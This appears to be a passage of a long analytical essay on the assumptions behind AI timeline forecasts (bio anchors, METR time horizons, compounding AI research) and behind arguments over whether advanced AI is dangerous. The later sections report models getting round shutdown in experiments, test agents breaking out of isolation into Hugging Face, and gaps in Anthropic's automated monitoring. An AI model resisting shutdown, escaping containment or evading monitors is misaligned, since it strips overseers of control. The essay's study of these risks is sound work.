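In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally means any device for reducing it. His reply corrects Lighthill's history but doesn't show that anyone had a device that worked in general. McCarthy also shared much of Lighthill's outlook. He wrote that most researchers expected to need better ways of representing knowledge before programs could acquire much of it automatically. Modern networks instead learn their own representations. He also thought master-level chess would probably require programs that could use general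 patterns of pieces, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching about 200 million positions a second.

A reader in 1973 could have watched for programs that learned to outdo the people who wrote them. Arthur Samuel had already written one in the 1950s, a draughts program that learned to play better than he did.

### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation the training would need. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. She then estimated the growth rate of "effective compute", which is the computation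 developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the error mainly to an underestimate of how fast better methods would raise efficiency. Cotra's model and a later version of it assumed gains of 30 percent a year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Overall, they had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold.

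If developers need N times as much effective compute as they have, and it grows by a factor g each year, they will need log N / log g years. For a trillionfold increase, about the distance Alexander describes, this gives:

| Growth assumed | Yearly factor | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Cotra's figures with efficiency corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Measured growth | 10.7 | 11.7 |

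Cotra's dates were later than those this simple calculation gives, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. But correcting the efficiency figure alone removes most of the difference.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research suggested that she should have raised it instead, because efficiency had improved much faster on difficult tasks than on tasks that programs could already do. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

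Kelvin's answer got worse when he used better inputs because his model had the wrong structure. With Cotra's kind of model, better inputs move the date to about 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour, but 2030 looks right to him because it matches what many people now expect, and he co-wrote one of the best-known forecasts of early AGI. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can check how much computation it requires. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating this requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

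An error in the estimate of how much computation is required matters less when growth is fast. If the estimate is ten times too low, the forecast date moves back by 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate but about one year at the measured rate. A worse possibility is that no amount of computation is enough with present methods. The assumption that some amount is enough will look false if developers use more computation than the brain comparison calls for and their models still can't do most intellectual work.

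### Extending METR's time horizon

Many current forecasts start from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

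The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. A month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, is five doublings further on:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a month of work |
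|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | August 2028 |
| 2023 | About 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | About 89 days | February 2027 |

The margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Using either end of that range moves the last date by about three months, while the choice of starting year moves it by a year and a half. Forecasters can't tell from the data which year is right. Those who start in 2024 assume that whatever sped up progress then will continue, and those who start in 2019 assume it will fade.

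The measured trend also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had human times that METR had measured, and the rest had estimated times.

These gaps are why METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. When a model can do nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than almost all of them. The estimate then depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

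Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that shape by letting the curve bend. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But this can't fully explain the fast progress, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and the rise from there to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes implies a doubling time of about 113 days.

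*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found the trend more robust than the individual time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

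### What half the time leaves out

A model that succeeds half the time is useful when someone can cheaply check its work and try again, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. For other work, half is far too low. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. A model with horizon h would then complete a task of length t with probability

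0.5^(t/h)

With a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, such a model would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of about 5 hours, 99 percent on tasks of 14 minutes and 99.9 percent on tasks of less than a minute and a half. A forecaster who expects AI to take over a job has to say how reliable the AI must be to do it. If the 80 percent horizon stops growing in step with the 50 percent horizon, the 50 percent horizon will no longer be a good guide to the length of tasks AI can do reliably.

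The other doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from inside two companies. AI models succeeded 80 percent of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is Naam's own, adjusted upwards to allow for faulty tools and unclear instructions. Extending METR's trend to current models gives task lengths 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

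Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and someone who knows the particular code may finish up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the rest comes from real work being messy, whereas a benchmark has to consist of tasks that a machine can score.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months and the gap stays the same size, real work runs 20 months behind the benchmark, so the predicted progress still happens, but later. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. But four months is a short time, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Another year of such figures from several companies, covering the same kinds of task,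 would show whether the gap is growing.

METR has begun to study less tidy work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction.

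### Do gains in AI research compound?

The shortest forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research, that the better models this produces will speed it up further, and so on. For this to happen, each gain has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and every later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before it. The time for each generation then depends on how much the previous one speeds up research:

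| Speed-up from each generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 times | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months |

If the top row continued forever, any number of generations would fit into 48 months. In the bottom row, AI helps with the research at every stage, but progress still slows.

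The most important new evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but were very uncertain about that estimate. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

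This is better evidence than a company's own estimate, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted the findings that METR considered most useful, saying they could help other developers. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion, and the redactions make it harder to tell who is right.

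Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, one doubling doesn't show that gains compound. It could be a one-time gain from researchers adopting good AI assistants. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the results from publicly released models alone would fit a single jump followed by a steady rate, but says the results from unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop described above.) His argument depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

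OpenAI's short task lengths also don't settle whether AI is speeding up research. A researcher can get more done by handing over many ten-minute tasks, so AI could be helping well before it can manage a project alone. The short task lengths are stronger evidence against forecasts in which AI soon does the research unaided.

Several forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warns that some people are overreacting. He also asks why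 anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had already been saying.

The compounding assumption will have failed if AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research through 2027 but the company's pace stays at about twice what it used to be. The case for compounding will be much stronger than it is now if, at several companies, each successive step of equal size in capability takes less time than the last and spending can't explain it.

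### Forecasts of slow progress

Forecasts of slow progress need an obstacle that lasts. In talks in 2023, LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models could never be reliable over long answers. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent. The formula is correct for errors that are independent, permanent and equally likely at every step. But developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often notice a mistake and go back to correct it. The error rate can also fall, and halving a small e roughly doubles the length a model can manage at the same accuracy. METR's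 rising horizons are therefore compatible with LeCun's formula only if e has fallen.

LeCun also argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works. Progress in mathematics is barely relevant to that claim. If a system built mainly on a language model could do housework in homes it had never seen, that would be evidence against his claim.

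The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that larger networks would not reason reliably unless developers combined them with older methods based on explicit symbols. Some benchmarks seemed to support this kind of view. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In mid-2024, a leading language model solved only about 5 percent of them. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within the contest's cost limit. On a harder second version, the best scores rose from under 5 percent to more than 50 percent during 2025.

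Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also rose, from 2 percent before o3 to 40.7 percent by the end of 2025. The low early score had shown what models couldn't yet do, but some readers had treated it as evidence of a lasting limit. Marcus has a partial defence, because current systems often write and run ordinary computer code, which he counts as the kind of combination he recommended. His complaint about reliability also fits OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes better than it fits the benchmark scores.

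Expert forecasters have also underestimated AI progress over longer periods. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts for a single year have been much better. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. The median forecast was 62 percent for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 60 percent for simple computer tasks, while the actual scores were 82 and 72.6 percent. Both forecasts were too low, so people who know about the earlier underestimates may still not have corrected for them fully.

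A better argument for a slowdown gives a reason why the recent speed can't last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing. If a developer raises that share from 1 percent to 50 percent, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computation even if the total doesn't change. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from more chips and power. Ord has made a similar argument.

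The argument assumes that nobody will find a much more efficient way to use the same computation. Cotra's estimate failed because of roughly the same assumption. The argument will have failed if horizons keep growing tenfold a year for a year or two after the share has levelled off. Shortages of power, chips or data could also slow progress, but METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in the following 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the visit.

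### Assumptions that opposing forecasters share

Claims that AI is improving exponentially and claims that it is hitting a wall both require a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between runners. Ten more points might turn a toy into a useful tool or make no noticeable difference. In Fithian's result, for example, two tenfold increases in human time turned out to be very different steps for a machine.

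Lewis's objection also applies to a claim that AI progress has doubled in speed, since that claim assumes that equal steps on Anthropic's index are equal improvements. The objection has less force against forecasts of particular events. We can check whether a model can carry out a month-long project that its user would otherwise have paid someone to do, whatever scale we use to measure progress. People who disagree about the trend could choose such projects, a date and a judge before they know how the models will do.

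Forecasters on both sides also tend to assume that developers will be free to keep advancing AI. Zvi points out that an agreement among companies or governments to slow down would make all the dates later. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 could then turn out wrong because people believed it and agreed to slow down, so a missed date alone would not show that the reasoning about the technology was wrong.

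## Assumptions in arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous

Knowing when developers will build very capable AI would not settle whether it will be dangerous. People who agree on the timing still reach opposite conclusions about the danger, often from premises they never state. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent depended on at least one premise that the speaker left out. The guests left out less than 10 percent of their factual claims and forecasts, about a third of their claims about causes, and over 40 percent of their value judgements.

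On existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Language models were used to infer the unstated premises, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers, so another analyst might infer some of the premises differently.

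Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. This supports his conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. But nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either, so to show that disaster is likely, he would also need to show that an ordinary bug would probably be fatal.

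### The case for danger

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were answering critics of their own work, complained that those critics have no standard argument to respond to. They settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and Soares is its president. A version of the argument that many worried people would recognise runs:

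1. Developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Developers will not be able to ensure that these goals are the ones they intended.
3. A capable system with unintended goals will usually pursue them better by gaining power and avoiding shutdown.
4. Once a system does this successfully, people will not get another chance to correct it.
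5. So building such systems will probably end in catastrophe.

Part of premise 1 used to be controversial. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, people once debated whether developers would make AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human approving each step. Developers have now done all three. Claims about how capable the agents will become are still forecasts.

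The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a system with unintended goals would pursue them in ways that are disastrous for people. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects such systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade for what they want, which could leave people better off. His alternative depends on the assumption that these systems would have a reason to keep trading. Trade is safer than conquest for a system that might lose a fight, but a system that could easily win one would need some other reason.

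### Do language models count against the older argument?

For years, MIRI's writers illustrated premise 2 with machines that took instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

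Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was evidence against this part of the case. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He separated three problems:

- Understanding: the system can work out what people value.
- Specification: developers have something they can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones.
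- Motivation: the system acts on those values.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people, and that it had always thought giving an AI the right motives would be hard. But he quoted talks and papers in which MIRI's researchers also treated specifying human values as hard. GPT-4 could now judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an average person, so he thought the researchers should admit that specifying values was easier than they had expected.

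Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because developers have no dependable way to put a chosen goal into a system's preferences, as opposed to its predictions, and a complicated goal makes this harder.

Commenters then debated whether GPT-4 gives developers a simpler way to specify human values. One suggested that a short piece of code could now point to human values by asking the model what is good. A defender of MIRI replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

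Barnett is at least partly right about the history. He quotes an admission from MIRI's side that its researchers had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in general science. But the argument for danger no longer depends on the premise that people can't write their values down, because developers instead train models on human writing and reward behaviour they approve of. Premise 2 now requires the assumption that goals which produce good behaviour in training will often fail when a system becomes more capable or meets unfamiliar situations. GPT-4's good answers are weak evidence about that, because nobody had given it much power or tested it far outside familiar conditions.

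To make this newer premise useful, its proponents should say what would count against it. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, gave an example that people on both sides could check. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier (2025) finds it suspicious that MIRI's conclusion has survived such large changes in its premises. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares argued that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training they don't fully understand. Either the conclusion never depended on how people build AI, or its defenders found a new premise to support an old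 belief. Finding a better argument for a belief isn't illogical, but a reader should judge the new premise on its own evidence and give it no extra credit because the belief is old.

Collier thinks the new premise is weaker than it looks. Developers train current models on human writing, and the models' failures have often been recognisably human. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using the product. Developers have also made openly hostile behaviour rare. But she agrees that methods that worked on a small model in 2023 may not work on much more capable models.

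### Would a capable system resist being shut down?

An obvious objection to the case for danger is that people could switch a misbehaving system off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the usual reply, that a capable system would resist. To support a conclusion about existential risk, he argues, the reply has to show that it is difficult to design a competent agent that will stop when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone asks it to. He reconstructs the standard argument roughly like this:

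1. For a wide range of goals, a system has a better chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running.
2. So a system with such a goal will probably try to keep running.
3. So it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad finds two gaps in the argument that an AI system would avoid being shut down. First, a system may have several goals, and staying on might help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting people's wishes. We can't predict what it will do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Second, the argument is about shutdown in general, not shutdown during a catastrophe. A catastrophe would prevent many goals from being achieved, so a system with those goals would have a strong reason to stop. Closing these gaps would require showing that the system cares little about human welfare or that its other goals would outweigh it.

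Experiments have found some resistance to shutdown, but Thorstad doubts that they support the larger claim. In the most thorough study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rates fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

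These results suggest that much of the resistance came from an ambiguous instruction, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. The results also come from a harmless task and from models that developers have since replaced. Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to the inference that this resistance would lead to catastrophes.

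Elliott Thornley imagines an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. He proves from six assumptions that an agent which prefers the results of staying on will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad points out that an agent which respects people's wishes would care whether it had interfered once someone had asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so it could change which result the agent prefers.

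Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation it never encountered in training. They assume that every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely, however it ranks the new options. If shutdown is one of ten lasting outcomes the agent could choose, and nothing distinguishes them, there is only about a one in ten chance that the agent will prefer it. Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

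Thorstad shows that these arguments support fears of catastrophe less than people often suppose. He doesn't show that shutdown would be easy, and his more hopeful picture assumes that the agent cares at least somewhat about people and that someone notices the danger in time to request a shutdown. He also sets aside whether the agent would deceive its programmers, which could keep anyone from making the request.

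Premises 2 and 3 are not independent. Suppose developers have a 50 percent chance of instilling badly wrong goals, and that a system resists shutdown 80 percent of the time if its goals are wrong but 5 percent if they are right. The overall chance of resistance is 42.5 percent. Multiplying this by the 50 percent chance of wrong goals, as if the two were independent, gives about 21 percent, but the chance of both is actually 40 percent. The dependence can also be reassuring, because better methods for instilling goals would also reduce resistance to shutdown.

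Mistaking the cause of resistance to shutdown can also lead to a needless loss in performance. Thorstad describes a training method that makes agents indifferent to how long they run, so that they choose a short or a long run at random. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 101 in a long one. An ordinary agent would take the 101, while the indifferent agent would average 51. That loss might be worth accepting if resistance threatens catastrophe, but not if clearer instructions would prevent the resistance.

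### How many chances will people get?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, that is, giving it goals that are safe for people. They say engineers usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody would survive a failed attempt. Collier objects that if AI improves gradually, people will have many chances to learn from weaker systems. She thinks their book therefore assumes a sudden leap in ability and barely defends that assumption.

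*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal that takes its title from the book's initials, disputes both points. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had described the assumed leap in too extreme a way. She still held that the argument needs a radical break between the first system able to take over and everything before it. Otherwise, she asked, why would studying earlier failures not help to control that system? *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reports that other reviewers noticed the same assumption. (FOOM is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.)

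Part of this dispute is about what "one attempt" means. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) argued over whether he was denying that people can learn from experiments. His defenders said he wasn't, because a critical attempt is one whose failure prevents another, and people can learn a great deal beforehand but still not enough. One defender compared the critics to someone who, when asked whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, answers that selling pictures brings in money.

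The number of attempts therefore matters less than how many of the fatal flaws show up in weaker systems, where developers can find and fix them. Suppose people get only one critical attempt with a superintelligence that could have ten fatal flaws, and developers have a 90 percent chance of removing each flaw in advance. If the chances are independent, developers will remove all ten only 35 percent of the time. Raising the chance per flaw to 99 percent raises that figure to 90 percent.

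The evidence so far doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese. Collier replies that many methods of supervision have worked, so past failures are a reason for care but not for certainty. She would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high risk, but she rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will definitely die.

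*Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, counts cheating and deception by current models as warnings of worse to come. Collier sees a tension between using such incidents as evidence of danger and claiming that research on the same models can teach us little about preventing it. Both claims can be true, since an incident may be evidence of a danger without revealing how to prevent it, but this has to be shown for each kind of failure.

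People may discover a false assumption in time and still fail to act on it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post says, without giving a source, that at least two Soviet specialists had worked out before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode in the circumstances in which one did. According to the reader, the authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on written instructions, but the control room did not display a number that operators needed in order to follow them.

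### The case for reassurance

Arguments that AI will be manageable also have several parts:

1. AI systems will remain tools that act within limits set by people.
2. Institutions will adopt them slowly enough to find and fix problems.
3. Developers can test dangerous abilities in isolated environments.
4. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and stop it before it does harm.
5. So AI will probably not cause a catastrophe.

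The argument for danger depends on all its premises being true, but the four reasons for reassurance are more like layers of protection, and one might be enough if the others fail. They are less reassuring if they share an assumption. For example, all four are much less useful if people don't notice in time that something has gone wrong.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in detail in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to reorganise buildings and working methods to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system will have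 to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gives it an important one, and that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail in those earlier jobs.

One reply to the objection that a more intelligent system could not be controlled is that people can control a system without giving it perfect goals, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. These are ordinary methods in engineering and computer security.

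LeCun relies more on competition between AI systems. According to Koçak and colleagues, he argues that people will have AI assistants at least as capable as any system trying to manipulate them, and that these will block attacks the way spam filters block junk email. He adds that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead. His argument assumes that defenders will have comparable systems when an attack happens, and that defending is not much harder than attacking. It also assumes that the assistants will be on their users' side, which is the problem in premise 2 of the case for danger.

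### Containment and monitoring in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR's investigation, published in August, found that many of the agents had also communicated with one another. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

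The claim that test environments reliably contain AI is therefore false as a general premise. Anyone arguing that a system is safe now has to explain why its particular test environment will contain it. The incident also shows that the argument from slow adoption is incomplete. Even very slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a failure during a developer's own testing, which happens before anyone else uses the system.

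Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. Their essay discusses accidents and misuse, so an accident doesn't refute it, and they recommend several kinds of protection because any one can fail. People did discover the break-in and respond. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is an unintended goal but a much narrower one than taking over the world. The incident is better evidence for the first half of premise 3 in the case for danger, that systems will sometimes break rules to pursue a goal, than for the claim that nobody could stop them.

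Monitoring is another layer with known gaps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks the company had designed. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. If it caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, it detected between 23 and 47 percent of all attempts. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

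A 30 percent detection rate is more useful against some threats than others. If a model misbehaves ten times, and each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of being caught, the chance that all ten go undetected is only about 3 percent. But if the monitoring consistently misses a particular kind of attack, as these results suggest, repeating that attack doesn't make it easier to catch. A single undetected attempt might also be enough to do serious harm.

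Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only if the reasoning that guides its actions appears in the text, in a form that people or other programs can understand. Some participants in the dispute over the book expect developers to let models reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, because this could make them more capable. A developer that relies on monitoring could treat such a change as a signpost that this assumption no longer holds. Its earlier evidence of safety would not apply until it had another way to follow the model's reasoning.

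### The argument from false alarms

Some optimists argue that people have often wrongly panicked about new technologies, so they are probably wrong about AI too. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a version based on old fears about coffee and replies that people have also ignored correct warnings, for example about tobacco and leaded petrol. One false alarm shows only that alarms can be false. To support their conclusion, optimists would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks that almost nobody who makes the argument has tried.

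Alexander then applies the objection to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power to warn against assuming that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander had liked this example, but it has the same structure as the coffee example. Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

A longer list of examples would not fix the argument if people chose them in a biased way. Suppose 100 technologies each attracted a serious warning, and 30 of the warnings were correct. Governments and companies then abandoned 25 of the 30 dangerous technologies. Someone who looks only at the 75 still in use will find that 5 of the warnings, or about 7 percent, were correct, when the true figure was 30 percent. The problem that Tegmark and Bostrom described also applies to warnings about human extinction,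 since nobody would be left to count a correct one.

Past alarms, like old forecasts, can provide evidence if someone collects them by a fair rule, but only about similar claims. Coffee has little in common with AI, so past alarms about coffee are weak evidence about AI. Climate science's equivalent of an early AI warning may be Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of global warming from carbon dioxide, which Planned Obsolescence mentions. His estimate was speculative by the standards of his day, and scientists didn't reach anything like a consensus until about eighty years later.

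### "AI is different"

People who are worried about AI often answer historical comparisons by arguing that earlier technologies did not make plans or improve their own designs, so we can learn little from their history about a system that does both. This reply can be correct, since a precedent is useful only when the cases are alike in the relevant way.

The assumption that a superintelligence would differ from current AI can be used to dismiss any evidence that advanced AI is not dangerous. If a critic points to slow adoption, a defender can say that a superintelligence would find a way round it. If current models behave well, the defender can say that future ones will be different. Since nobody has seen a superintelligence, the defender can always imagine some difference that saves the argument. But if no observation could weaken the defender's belief, observations can't support it either.

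Saying in advance how AI is different solves part of this problem. One specific difference is that an AI agent can look for weaknesses in the barriers around it. This explains why the safety record of passive machines is a poor guide, and it implies that agents will sometimes get through barriers their developers thought were secure, as the events of July 2026 confirmed. However, the claim that AI is different because it will be intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle assumes what it is supposed to prove.

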